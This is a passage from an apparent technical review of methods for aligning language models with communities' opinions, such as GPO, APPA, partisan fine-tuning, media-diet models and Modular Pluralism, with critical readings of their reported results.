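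A context sample consists of a survey question and the share of the group that chose each option, so "a few answers" means the group's answers to a few questions. A community would still have to put each question to enough members to estimate the shares.

The simpler baselines were a uniform guess, the unmodified language model, the best of three persona prompts, and a prompt that listed the context samples. Zhao and colleagues also trained a separate model for each group on its context samples, either with SFT or as a reward model, which did worse than SFT with so few samples. In-context fine-tuning was the baseline most similar to GPO in design. Both use meta-learning, but in-context fine-tuning trains the language model itself, through a LoRA adapter, to predict a group's answers from samples in the prompt.

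GPO had the highest alignment scores on both datasets. On OpinionQA, it beat the next best method, in-context fine-tuning, by an average of 7.1%. On GlobalOpinionQA, it beat the next best method by 8.4%, and in-context fine-tuning took about 4.7 times as long to train on the same type of GPU. Listing the samples in a prompt without training made the language model's predictions worse than giving it no information about the group.

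With Alpaca's embeddings, GPO's average score on OpinionQA was 0.93. If the 7.1% is a relative gain, a rival that far behind would score about 0.87. GPO would then reduce the distance from the group by nearly half, from 0.13 to 0.07.

Some of GPO's lead may come from having learned how people in general answer the test questions. Zhao and colleagues kept the test groups out of training, but they don't describe doing the same with the test questions. The surveys asked every group the same questions, so GPO was probably trained on other groups' answers to the test questions. The prompting methods and the models trained on one group didn't have those answers. In-context fine-tuning did, so GPO's 7.1% lead over it is a fairer measure of GPO's design than its larger leads over the other methods.

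Like Suh and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues didn't compare their method with an average answer. To show that GPO does more than return an average, they plot its predictions for six groups on a question about climate change. The predictions favor one answer for Hindus and are balanced across answers for college graduates, matching the real data. But a few selected questions aren't enough to determine how much of GPO's accuracy depends on the context.

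In a third test, Zhao and colleagues applied GPO to individuals. They drew 100 respondents from each of 15 surveys and took 30 of each person's answers, 12 as context and 18 as targets. They trained GPO on 40% of the people and counted how often its top-scoring option matched a new person's choice. GPO was the most accurate method across the 15 topics. On 14 of them, however, they did not compare it with SFT or reward models trained on each person, because fitting about a thousand such models was impractical.

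### A reward function on paper

In all these tests, the added network made the predictions, and the language model's own output never changed. Zhao and colleagues also propose, but did not test, using the network as a drop-in reward function that could pick the best of several responses or supply the scores for reinforcement learning. If a group has rated single responses, GPO would predict its rating of a new one. If the group has chosen between pairs, each context item would hold two responses and the group's choice, and GPO would predict the choice for a new pair. To find the best of several responses, it would compare every pair and count the wins, which would take 45 comparisons for ten responses.

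Zhao and colleagues tested only multiple-choice answers and left longer texts to later work. They note that survey samples may not represent a whole group, and that all their data were in English, which may distort the views of people with another native language. Matching a group could make a model less helpful or more harmful, especially if the group's preferences are harmful. They trained the network from scratch and suggest that starting from a pretrained language model might help it with unfamiliar material.

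### Federated training and APPA

In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained GPO's network without gathering the groups' answers in one place. They used federated learning, in which each group trains its own copy of the network and sends only the weights to a server. The server averages the weights, giving groups with more data more influence, and sends the result back for the next round.

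With 60% of GPO's 14 countries used for training, a federated version of GPO reportedly scored about 4% higher on alignment than ordinary GPO. It also reportedly trained 46% faster, because it settled after 634 rounds and ordinary GPO took 1,180 passes through the groups. But each country trained six times per round in the federated version and only once per pass in ordinary GPO, so the federated version needed 3,804 training passes per country, more than three times as many. The extra training could also explain its higher score.

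The same team then used the network as a reward function. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) trained one small language model this way, and *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) extended the work to three. The language model reads a survey question and writes a share for each option. Each group's copy of the network predicts the group's shares, using a few of the group's real answers as context. The closer the two sets of shares are, the higher the reward from that group. A server combines the groups' rewards and uses them to update the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

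The three models in APPA had between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters. Srewa and colleagues compared the average of the groups' rewards, the lowest reward, and a weighted combination that favors groups whose rewards have been low so far. A group with a running average reward of h gets a weight proportional to exp((1 − h)/0.1), so a group at 0.70 gets 2.7 times the weight of a group at 0.80. The weighted combination raised the score of the worst-matched group by up to 28% compared with plain averaging.

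APPA shows that GPO's network can supply the rewards for training a language model, at least on the multiple-choice surveys where that network already worked. But the trained model gives one answer for all groups. APPA uses the separate predictors to find a compromise between groups, not to represent a single community.

The scores also depend on how accurate the predictors are, because Srewa and colleagues use their predictions in place of the real survey results. With Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the average score across countries was 0.861 and the lowest was 0.843. The scores could be this close because the compromise suits every country, or because the network predicts much the same shares for all of them. Only a comparison with the real survey results could show which explanation is right.

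### GPO as a judge of chatbot responses

Several teams have since tested whether GPO can pick the response that an individual user, rather than a group, would prefer. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) adapted GPO much as Zhao and colleagues had suggested. Their version embeds the user's prompt together with both responses, and the score is 0 if the user chose the first response and 1 if the user chose the second.

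SynthesizeMe tested Group Preference Optimization on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models, and on 723 participants in PRISM, an international study of people's conversations with chatbots. The paper kept only questions on which reasonable people might disagree and removed pairs of replies on which five language-model judges all agreed. Its own method, also called SynthesizeMe, has a language model guess the reasons for a user's past choices and keep the guesses that help predict other choices. It then uses those guesses to write a description of the user for the judge.

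In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran GPO on the same two benchmarks. P-GenRM is a judge that writes a description of the user and a weighted scoring guide before it scores the responses. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) presents a rival form of meta-learning, in which a user's score for a response is a weighted sum of two shared scoring functions. Training looks for starting weights that can be fitted to a user with one small adjustment based on a few of that user's choices. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write pairs of responses of similar general quality, one that meets a user's personal criteria and one that violates them.

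The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent for methods built on Llama-3.1-8B. The third column shows results for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, which judges responses the same way for every user.

| Study and data | GPO | Same verdict for all users | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 56.7 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM | 56.5 | 64.3 | 62.7 |
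| Zhang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 57.9 | 67.2 | 72.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, PRISM | 57.3 | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| *One Adapts to Any*, PRISM | 64.2 | 64.4 | 65.3 |
| *One Adapts to Any*, summaries of Reddit posts | 68.0 | 67.8 | 69.6 |
| Ma and colleagues, arts and entertainment | 58.8 | 59.3 | |
| Ma and colleagues, lifestyle | 66.5 | 57.5 | |
| Ma and colleagues, society and culture | 67.6 | 60.9 | |

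In the first four rows, GPO is not far above chance and 6 to 12 points behind an ordinary reward model, which does not take the user into account. But GPO had much less training data. The ordinary reward model learned from the unfiltered datasets, which in Ryan and colleagues' study held tens of thousands of pairs. GPO learned from 280 PRISM participants and from 23 Chatbot Arena users, in a dataset where the typical user had made seven choices. On OpinionQA it had also learned from only 9 to 18 groups, but each came with about 500 questions. On PRISM, GPO still did 0.3 to 2.4 points better, depending on model size, than a judge whose prompt gave the user's demographic details.

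*One Adapts to Any* makes a more even comparison by giving both GPO and the ordinary reward model embeddings from a language model already trained as a reward model. GPO's accuracy on PRISM was 64.2%, about 7 points higher than in the other studies, though part of the difference arises because those studies removed easy pairs. GPO's low scores in those studies therefore reflect its training data and embeddings more than its design. But GPO only tied with the ordinary reward model, which ignores the user, so a handful of the user's past choices added almost nothing to its accuracy.

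The same caution applies to competing methods. On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM beats GPO by 14.8 points, but the ordinary reward model, which uses no information about the user, also beats GPO by 9.3 points. On PRISM, P-GenRM beats GPO by 8 points and the ordinary reward model beats it by 6.

GPO clearly outperformed the ordinary reward model in Ma and colleagues' data, but these results don't test adaptation from a few examples. The dataset contains only one question per user, so there are no earlier choices to use as context, and Ma and colleagues had to modify GPO to run it.

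*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem as GPO with a different mechanism. GPO passes a user's past choices directly to its transformer. EpiPersona first matches those choices to the nearest entries in a shared codebook, a learned set of vectors that represent recurring types of preference. It then combines those entries with the current conversation to score a response. This is meant to separate a person's lasting tastes from what mattered in one conversation.

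EpiPersona's accuracy was 58.5% to 60.2% on PRISM and 57.5% to 59.6% on Chatbot Arena, which is 0.8 to 5.7 points above GPO's. On Chatbot Arena, the margins of error are about as large as the biggest of these gains. The GPO figures and their margins of error are identical to those of Ryan and colleagues, so they are not a second measurement of GPO.

GPO's weaker results on chatbot responses may also reflect the kind of answers it receives. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) analyzes a simplified transformer that predicts a new preference from a person's earlier ones. As in the traffic example, its prediction is an average of the context signals, each weighted by a learned similarity to the new item. In this analysis, yes-or-no choices limit how well such a network can adapt to an unfamiliar type of person, and a continuous signal of preference strength removes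 this limit. The paper uses response time as that signal. Dividing similar people's average choice by their average response time gives a number proportional to the strength of the preference.

Survey shares already include this information, because a 90–10 split and a 55–45 split are different inputs, while a single user's choice is only a 0 or a 1. A community could also supply shares for chatbot responses by having many members vote on the same pair, but the comparisons above all used individuals' choices.

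## What does a model learn from a community's own writing?

Continued training uses the comments a community has already posted, which may number in the millions even if the community has never answered a survey. Developers adjust a model's weights so that each next word in the comments becomes more probable given the words before it, as in the model's original training on general text. Nobody labels the comments by the opinions they express. If many members write that a politician is a hero, the word "hero" becomes more probable after that politician's name, and researchers infer the group's opinion from shifts of this kind. The method also ignores the upvotes on some forums, which other methods use as preference labels.

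Continued training on a community's writing gives more weight to members who write more. Suppose ten of a forum's hundred members write 50 posts each in favor of a rule, and the other ninety write one post each against it. Then 500 of the 590 posts (85%) support the rule, although 90% of the members oppose it.

### Partisan tweets

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on US Democrats and Republicans in *COMMUNITYLM*. They started with about 1.07 million active US Twitter users and a list of 930 politicians' accounts. They counted users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. They set different thresholds so that the sample would reflect Twitter, which had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. This gave them 182,788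 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans.

Jiang and colleagues took 4.76 million tweets from each side and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each set. They used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The tweets run from January 2019 to April 10, 2020. On that day the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, began asking 3,080 adults to rate 16 public figures and 14 groups, such as labor unions and feminists, from 0 to 100.

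For each of these 30 items, each model completed a prompt such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times. A separate classifier labeled every completion as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), and the average was the party's stance score. With 300 positive, 200 neutral and 500 negative completions, for example, the score would be −0.2. The study predicted that members of the party with the higher stance score would also have rated the item higher in the survey. It therefore used generated text to predict opinions and did not have the models judge anything.

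Democrats gave the higher rating to 21 of the 30 items, so always answering "Democrats" would be right 70% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of each method, with ranges covering four wordings of the prompt or two ways of searching.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, untrained on tweets, with the party named in the prompt | 72.0–77.3 |
| GPT-3 Curie, a larger model, with the party named in the prompt | 83.3–93.3 |
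| Keyword search by full name or surname | 86.7–93.3 |
| GPT-2 trained from scratch on the party's tweets | 86.0–90.7 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on the party's tweets | 84.7–97.3 |

The fine-tuned model's best result, 97.3% averaged over five runs, amounts to about 29 of the 30 items. Keyword search, which averages the sentiment of each party's tweets that mention the item, got 28 without a language model trained on the community. GPT-3 also got 28 with its best prompt, without seeing the tweets. The advantage of training was therefore about one item, and with two of the four prompts the fine-tuned model did worse than the best keyword search.

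One reason for the small advantage may be that the models often repeated their training data. Jiang and colleagues found that 65% of the Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's appeared there word for word, ignoring capitalization. So the trained models and the keyword search were largely scoring the same tweets. Jiang and colleagues trained for ten passes over the data and recommend fewer for anyone who wants less repetition. A trained model can still link different names for the same person, whereas the search lost two items when it looked for full names instead of surnames.

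The test was also fairly easy, because the parties' average ratings differed by at least 9.7 points on all but four items. The fine-tuned model got one item wrong, White people (a gap of 5.9 points), and GPT-3 got two wrong, Asian people (5.5) and Anthony Fauci (8.4). A model can also choose the more favorable party without accurately estimating how favorable its members are. Both models ranked the Democratic presidential candidate Andrew Yang highly, which Jiang and colleagues attributed to the kind of people who use Twitter.

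### The news a group follows

Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, trained models on what a group reads instead of what it writes. They took BERT, an early Google model that learns by filling in blanks, and adapted each copy to one outlet's coronavirus coverage from the week before a survey. The outlets were CNN, Fox News, the New York Times and National Public Radio, and a week's coverage averaged 384 articles. The researchers then compared each model's predictions with the Pew survey answers of people who named that outlet as their main source of news.

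Chu and colleagues turned each survey question into a sentence with a blank, such as one saying that closing most businesses is "____" to deal with the outbreak. They scored each answer by dividing its probability under the model adapted to an outlet's coverage by its probability under the original model. The original BERT gave "necessary" a probability of 0.188. If an adapted model gave it 0.25, the score would be 1.33, so the outlet's coverage would have made the word a third more probable. They also added in the probabilities of synonyms such as "required", because different words can express the same view.

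Across questions and outlets, the scores correlated at 0.46 with the share of people who chose each answer. The correlation was 0.27 for the original BERT's probabilities and only 0.19 for the adapted scores without synonyms. The predictions were better for groups who followed the news closely. But on consumer confidence, the overall correlation was only 0.10. It was 0.38 for questions about how the country's economy had changed, but negative for questions about how people's own finances had changed. News coverage contains little information about a reader's own finances, and the same limit would apply to any opinion that members form from their own experience.

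### Turning posts into questions and answers

GPT-2 can continue a tweet but can't reliably answer a multiple-choice question, so in *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, He, Chu and colleagues (2024) had a stronger model rewrite a community's posts before training. They collected four years of posts from five political forums on Reddit, including r/Liberal and r/Conservative, and three diet forums. The method has four steps.

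1. A program sorts the posts by topic and draws batches of 50 posts on one topic from each forum.
2. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, receives the batches from all the forums at once. It writes open-ended questions that the forums would answer differently, and an answer for each forum based only on the posts.
3. GPT-4o also writes multiple-choice questions and picks each forum's answer.
4. He and colleagues fine-tune a separate model for each forum on the open-ended answers, then test it on multiple-choice questions from batches that they left out of training.

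For instance, the answer for r/Liberal was that taxes on legal marijuana should pay for public services and health programs, while the answer for r/Anarcho_Capitalism was that there should be little or no tax on it. Writing all the questions cost about $2 for politics and $5 for diet.

The table compares the trained models with untrained models whose prompt named the forum. Each figure is the average percentage of four-option questions answered correctly.

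| Test questions | Llama-3.1-8B, forum named | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | GPT-3.5, forum named | GPT-3.5, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, topics may overlap with training | 61.6 | 60.2 | 51.2 | 58.8 |
| Politics, new topics | 54.9 | 55.5 | 64.2 | 62.6 |
| Diet, topics may overlap with training | 65.8 | 69.2 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| Diet, new topics | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.1 | 63.7 |

Training did better in six of the eight comparisons, but by an average of only 1.9 points over all eight. Doing both gave the best results for politics but slightly worse results than training alone for diet. He and colleagues report much larger gains over a third method, which puts 300 relevant posts in the prompt. With Llama, though, that method stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. It averaged 20% to 22% on politics, where many of the model's replies were irrelevant, and 27% to 28% on diet.

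These models stood in for popular forums, and even before fine-tuning they had some idea of what members of such forums think. Training is more clearly useful for a community that has no name a model would recognize, such as a cluster of accounts that share each other's posts. The accuracy figures also depend on GPT-4o, which wrote both the training answers and the correct answers to the test. A model could score well by learning how GPT-4o summarizes a forum. He and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate their results, and they had people check the test answers.

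### Changes in verdicts on hate speech and misinformation

Feng, Park and colleagues tested judging directly in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They assembled six similarly sized sets of text, one each for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning material from news outlets and from Reddit, and filtered out posts that a classifier marked as hateful. (Modular Pluralism, the system of advising models mentioned earlier, reuses their partisan text.) They then continued training GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on each set.

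Feng and colleagues used the political compass test to see whether the models' politics had changed. Its 62 statements produce a social score from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other shifts went in the expected direction but were small, and training for longer on more text did not push the model to the extremes. The test is imprecise. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave 300 variations of it to each of eight newer models and found that the language, the instructions and the answer format all changed the scores. A model that answers without regard to the statements can also score near the center.

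For the judging test, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and the four versions trained on left- or right-leaning text, using the same labeled examples of hate speech and, separately, of true and false political claims. For each task, the resulting classifiers differed only in which partisan text, if any, they had been trained on.

Overall accuracy on hate speech barely changed. Balanced accuracy, which weights hateful and harmless texts equally, was between 88.3% and 88.8% for all five on one version of the dataset. The next table breaks down the four partisan classifiers' scores by the group the hate speech targeted.

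| Target | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| Muslims | 89.98 | 89.90 | 88.68 | 89.26 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Jews | 89.85 | 89.50 | 89.74 | 89.00 |
| Asian people | 91.55 | 90.66 | 90.62 | 89.72 |
| Latinx people | 91.28 | 91.15 | 89.97 | 89.31 |
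| Women | 86.81 | 87.42 | 86.44 | 86.03 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |

Averaged over news and Reddit, the classifiers trained on left-leaning text did better on hate speech against eight of the ten groups, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Those trained on right-leaning text did better for Christians and White people, by 0.9 points each. Feng and colleagues also say right-leaning models protect men better, but this is true only of the one trained on news. The one trained on right-leaning Reddit text had the lowest score for men of all four classifiers. Feng and colleagues give margins of error of 0.2 to 0.7 points for overall balanced accuracy on hate speech but none for single groups, so the smaller gaps could be noise.

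The overall effect was larger for misinformation. Balanced accuracy was 88.8% for the original RoBERTa and 88.6% after training on left-leaning news, but it fell to 86.5% after right-leaning news and 86.0% after right-leaning Reddit. The left-trained and right-trained classifiers were each stricter with the other side's media. Both left-trained classifiers correctly rejected an item built around Donald Trump's claim that crime was reaching record levels, while both right-trained ones accepted it. The right-trained classifiers rejected an item about Bernie Sanders's claim that people in Flint paid three times as much for water as people in Burlington, while the left-trained ones accepted it. Combining the partisan classifiers raised accuracy to 90.9%, higher than any of them achieved alone.

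The study is good evidence that partisan text can change a judge's verdicts even after training on shared labels. But Feng and colleagues scored every classifier against the same labels, not against the verdicts of left- or right-leaning people, so the results don't show whether training on a community's posts brings a judge closer to that community's standards.

Recent studies of political influence on moderation have mostly used persona prompts, with mixed results. Debevc and colleagues gave Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models political roles. A free-market role moved one model's economic score on the compass from −2.73 to 6.94, and a Marxist role moved it to −7.42. But in hate-speech detection, the roles and their wording typically shifted the predicted probability of hate by at most 0.13. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) also reports minimal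 effects for posts that combine text and images. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found a clear partisan pattern in larger models. Left-wing and right-wing personas each detected more of the hate speech aimed at their own side, and the effect was strongest in Llama-3.1-70B.

None of these three studies trained a model on partisan text, so they don't show whether Feng and colleagues' findings hold for current models. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives* leaves a direct comparison between personas and political training to future work.

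### Style and opinion in newer models

Training on forum posts clearly changes how newer models write. For *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) collected 16 million comments from 112 Reddit forums about urban life and well-being. They trained a LoRA adapter for Granite 4.1-3B, a small IBM model, on replies from the ten largest forums, naming the forum in the prompt. They evaluated the text the model generated but did not compare the model with an opinion survey.

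Much of the improvement came from training on Reddit comments in general. Ghaffari and colleagues compared the spread of positive and negative sentiment in generated and real replies, where 0 would be a perfect match. The untrained model scored 0.302 and the forum-specific adapter scored 0.067. An adapter trained on all the comments together, without forum names, scored 0.090, achieving 90% of that improvement. The forum-specific replies still differed somewhat between forums, since a simple classifier that guessed which of the ten forums a reply imitated scored 0.26, compared with about 0.10 for chance.

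Training on social media posts may also improve opinion prediction in general. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that this training raised most models' scores on SimBench, a test of how well models predict human responses, but barely changed or slightly lowered the scores of a model that was already strong. Prompting has also improved. In *Handle with CARE* (2026), describing the community in the prompt made Gemini 3.1 Pro much better at reproducing how attitudes differ across 207 Reddit forums, without any training.

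GPT-2 and RoBERTa had never been trained to be helpful or balanced, whereas the models that developers now use as judges usually have. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on US election surveys. The base models were near the political center, and the tuned versions were all close to strong Democrats. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) changed political features inside a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The internal shift was the same in both, but the base model's text became partisan while the tuned model kept writing balanced replies on subjects such as abortion. Fine-tuning on community text could also change an instruction-tuned model's internal representations without changing its answers, though *The Neutral Mask* did not test this.

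*Digital Pantheon* (2026), which simulates coalition talks between political parties, counters this neutrality by training Gemma-3 27B in two stages. SFT on replies based on a party's manifesto teaches the model to speak as the party ("we will") instead of describing it from outside. DPO then makes neutral or opposing replies less probable, so that the model doesn't return to its usual balanced replies. Unlike plain continued training, DPO requires explicit preference labels.

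The amount and consistency of the writing also matter. *ParliaBench* (2025) trained models on speeches from the UK parliament and found that how well they fit a party depended mainly on how much text the party supplied and how coherent its ideology was, not on the party's size alone.

A community's posts also contain disagreement, and training can exaggerate the majority's share. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* using survey answers, so they could control the mixture exactly. They took questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They built eleven training sets in which one group's answers made up 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%, and used them to train three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

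On questions covered in training, all the models favored the larger side more than the data did. Part of this is expected when one counts only a model's top answer, because a model that learned a 70–30 split perfectly would still rank the majority's answer first every time. But Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared full answer distributions. On new questions, the models' leaning followed the training mixture between 30% and 70% and leveled off outside that range. Having a model reason before it answered reduced the exaggeration. If the same holds for ordinary posts, a judge trained on a forum where 30% of the posts dissent would give dissenters less than 30% of the weight.

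### Regional and national text

Several countries are building their own language models, partly in the hope that models trained on local text will learn local values. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models made for India with six global ones on 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indian and US opinion differ. The score for each question is the model's similarity to Indian answers minus its similarity to US answers, divided by the distance between the two countries' answers. It runs from −1 for full agreement with the United States to 1 for full agreement with India.

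None of the six Indian models leaned significantly toward India. Sarvam-M, the most capable, scored −0.22, further toward the United States than Mistral-3.1-24B, the global model it was built on. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 30% of Indians answered "very good" and 17% "very bad". Sarvam-M put 98% on "very bad", which 63% of Americans chose. Asking in Hindi moved two other models toward India, but only to 0.07 and 0.04.

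Agarwal and colleagues also compared four of the Indian models with the global models they were based on, using questions about Indian customs. Accuracy fell in three cases, from 57% to 45% in the worst, and rose in one, from 50% to 53%. They blame a shortage of text grounded in Indian culture, especially in the first stage of training. Developers usually choose regional text for its language and not for the opinions in it, so a model can learn Hindi from text that contains little about what Indians think of, for example, military rule. These results are therefore a weaker test of community writing than the partisan studies.

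The pattern extends beyond India. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies also lean toward American values, only slightly less than other models do. Selecting text for its values may work better. *Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) extracted value statements from each country's news sources, removed contradictory ones, and reported that alignment with national values rose by more than 5% on average. But the test statements also came from the news, so the gain shows closer agreement with a country's press, which may differ from what its residents would say in a survey. Removing contradictory statements also removes some of the disagreement a judge would need to reflect a divided public.

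## How do small community models work together with a larger model?

A model trained on a community's writing can also supply comments to a larger model instead of answering on its own. Many of the strongest models run only on their owners' servers, so outsiders can't train them on a community's text. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) trained several small community models and gave their comments to a larger model before it answered. The larger model's weights don't change, and a developer can cover another community by training one more small model.

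The studies in this section evaluated opinion prediction and generated text. None compared the combined system's verdicts on texts with a community's own verdicts.

### Six small models

Feng, Park and colleagues had assembled six collections of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and Reddit. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues trained a separate LoRA adapter on each collection, using Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as the base.

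The adapters may have left much of Mistral's original behavior in place. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues trained them with only one pass over each collection and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.000001. Suh and colleagues used rates 20 to 200 times higher when they trained adapters on survey answers. The example comments that Feng, Sorensen and colleagues print also read more like an assistant's balanced advice than like partisan posts. Two of them respond to a question about taking down 4chan, an anonymous and often offensive online forum. One covers the forum's role in spreading conspiracy theories, then its value for free speech, and ends with the conclusion that there was "a valid debate". The other covers both the benefit of a safer internet and the risk of censorship.

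### Summarizing, selecting and averaging

The larger model uses the comments in one of three ways, depending on the goal. To cover a range of views, it reads all six comments and writes a single reply that draws on them. In their roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues call this goal Overton pluralism, where a response includes the whole range of reasonable answers.

To answer for a named group, such as Republicans, the larger model picks the comment that best reflects the group. It then answers the question with that comment in its prompt and ignores the other five.

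To predict the answers of a whole population, the larger model reads one comment at a time and produces a separate opinion distribution after each. The system then averages the distributions. If dᵢ is the distribution after comment i and wᵢ is that community's share of the population, the result is

d = Σ wᵢ × dᵢ.

In an invented example with three communities, a survey asks whether taxes should rise, stay the same or fall.

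| Comment the larger model has read | Weight | Rise | Stay the same | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.5 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Right-leaning | 0.3 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Weighted average | | 46% | 27% | 27% |

The weighted average for "rise" is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.46. With equal weights, the averages would be 40%, 30% and 30%. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues suggest taking the weights from figures such as party registration, but used equal weights in their experiments. Even with correct weights, the average is accurate only if the larger model, which produces all the distributions, answers like left-leaning people after reading a left-leaning comment.

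The authors estimate that six 7-billion-parameter models add about 10% to the computation needed to run a 405-billion-parameter model. This estimate leaves out the larger model's extra computation, since averaging requires it to answer each question six times.

### Results on US groups

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues used OpinionQA to test how well the system answers for a named group. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model's answer matched the group's most common answer. The model "alone" received no information about the group, while the persona prompt named the group.

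| Larger model | Alone | Persona prompt | With community models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, base | 36.4 | 34.0 | 40.5 |
| Llama2-13B, chat | 44.8 | 45.6 | 50.8 |
| davinci-002 (an OpenAI base model) | 39.1 | 39.9 | 47.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 53.1 | 48.9 | 56.4 |

Adding the community models improved on the larger model alone in every case, by 3.3 to 8.3 points. For the two chat models, the average relative gain over the best alternative was 8.9% overall and 12.8% for political parties. The larger gain for parties is to be expected, since the training texts were partisan.

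However, ChatGPT's accuracy also rose by 5.5 points for men and women, from 53.1% to 58.6%, matching its gain over the best alternative for parties. No community model had trained specifically on men's or women's writing, so some of the benefit may come from reading any relevant comment before answering, regardless of whose writing the small model had learned from. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues don't report a comparison with comments from six untrained copies of Mistral, which would have tested this.

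In the test closest to judging, the larger model had to decide whether a value, such as free speech, supported or opposed a situation, such as taking down 4chan, or could go either way. With the community models, ChatGPT's balanced accuracy rose from 53.9% to 68.7%. The chat version of Llama2-13B rose from 33.0%, no better than guessing among three answers, to 56.0%. However, the correct answers came from a dataset about values, not from members of a community.

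### Results on countries

For GlobalOpinionQA, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues averaged the six distributions and measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the result and each country's survey answers. They report that the distance fell by 14.9% on average. The reduction varied by country, as the distances for the United States and Nigeria show.

| Larger model | United States, alone | United States, with community models | Nigeria, alone | Nigeria, with community models |
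|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, base | 0.283 | 0.217 | 0.274 | 0.296 |
| Llama2-13B, chat | 0.294 | 0.228 | 0.324 | 0.311 |
| davinci-002 | 0.329 | 0.237 | 0.322 | 0.266 |
| ChatGPT | 0.408 | 0.288 | 0.423 | 0.321 |

Compared with the larger model alone, the distance fell by an average of 25.8% for the United States and 9.3% for Nigeria. Adding the community models moved the base version of Llama2-13B away from Nigerian opinion. On its own, it had been slightly closer to Nigeria than to the United States, but with the community models it was closer to the United States. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues point out that the training texts are mostly American and Western.

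Averaging also makes a model's answers less certain. That alone could bring an overconfident model closer to a divided public, even if the comments contained nothing about the country. A test on moral dilemmas gives some evidence against this explanation. The target was full certainty when one action was clearly right and an even split when the case was ambiguous. With the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B, the community models reduced the distance to the target on ambiguous cases from 0.393 to 0.329. The distance on clear cases rose only from 0.012 to 0.024, so averaging didn't spread every answer equally.

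### Adding a missing community

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues then tried to correct the Western tilt by adding a seventh model, trained on descriptions of either Asian or African culture from CultureBank, a collection of cultural knowledge drawn from online communities. Adding the Asian model reduced the average distance from Japan and India by 5.2%, and adding the African model reduced the distance from Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. The distance from unrelated countries stayed about the same.

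The team also tried a larger change to the set of community models, training a culture model for each of several continents and adding these to the six partisan models. ChatGPT's average distance on GlobalOpinionQA fell from 0.316 to 0.300, but its score on OpinionQA, where lower is better, worsened from 0.346 to 0.470, possibly because having more comments to choose from led it to pick an unsuitable one for a US group more often. Developers who add a community should therefore check the results for the communities already covered.

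### How much of the comments reaches the reply

The method works only if the larger model uses the community models' comments. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues checked this for the summaries with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. They counted a comment as covered if at least one sentence in the final reply followed from it. On average, 51.2% of the comments were covered. Coverage was higher for comments from the models trained on Reddit (57.7%) than for comments from those trained on news (44.7%). They found no significant bias against the left or the right.

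In addition, 33.8% of the sentences in the replies didn't follow from any comment, so the larger model had added them. Llama3-8B and ChatGPT, the stronger models, covered more of the comments but also added more of their own material. The added material can make a reply more complete, but it also brings back the larger model's views.

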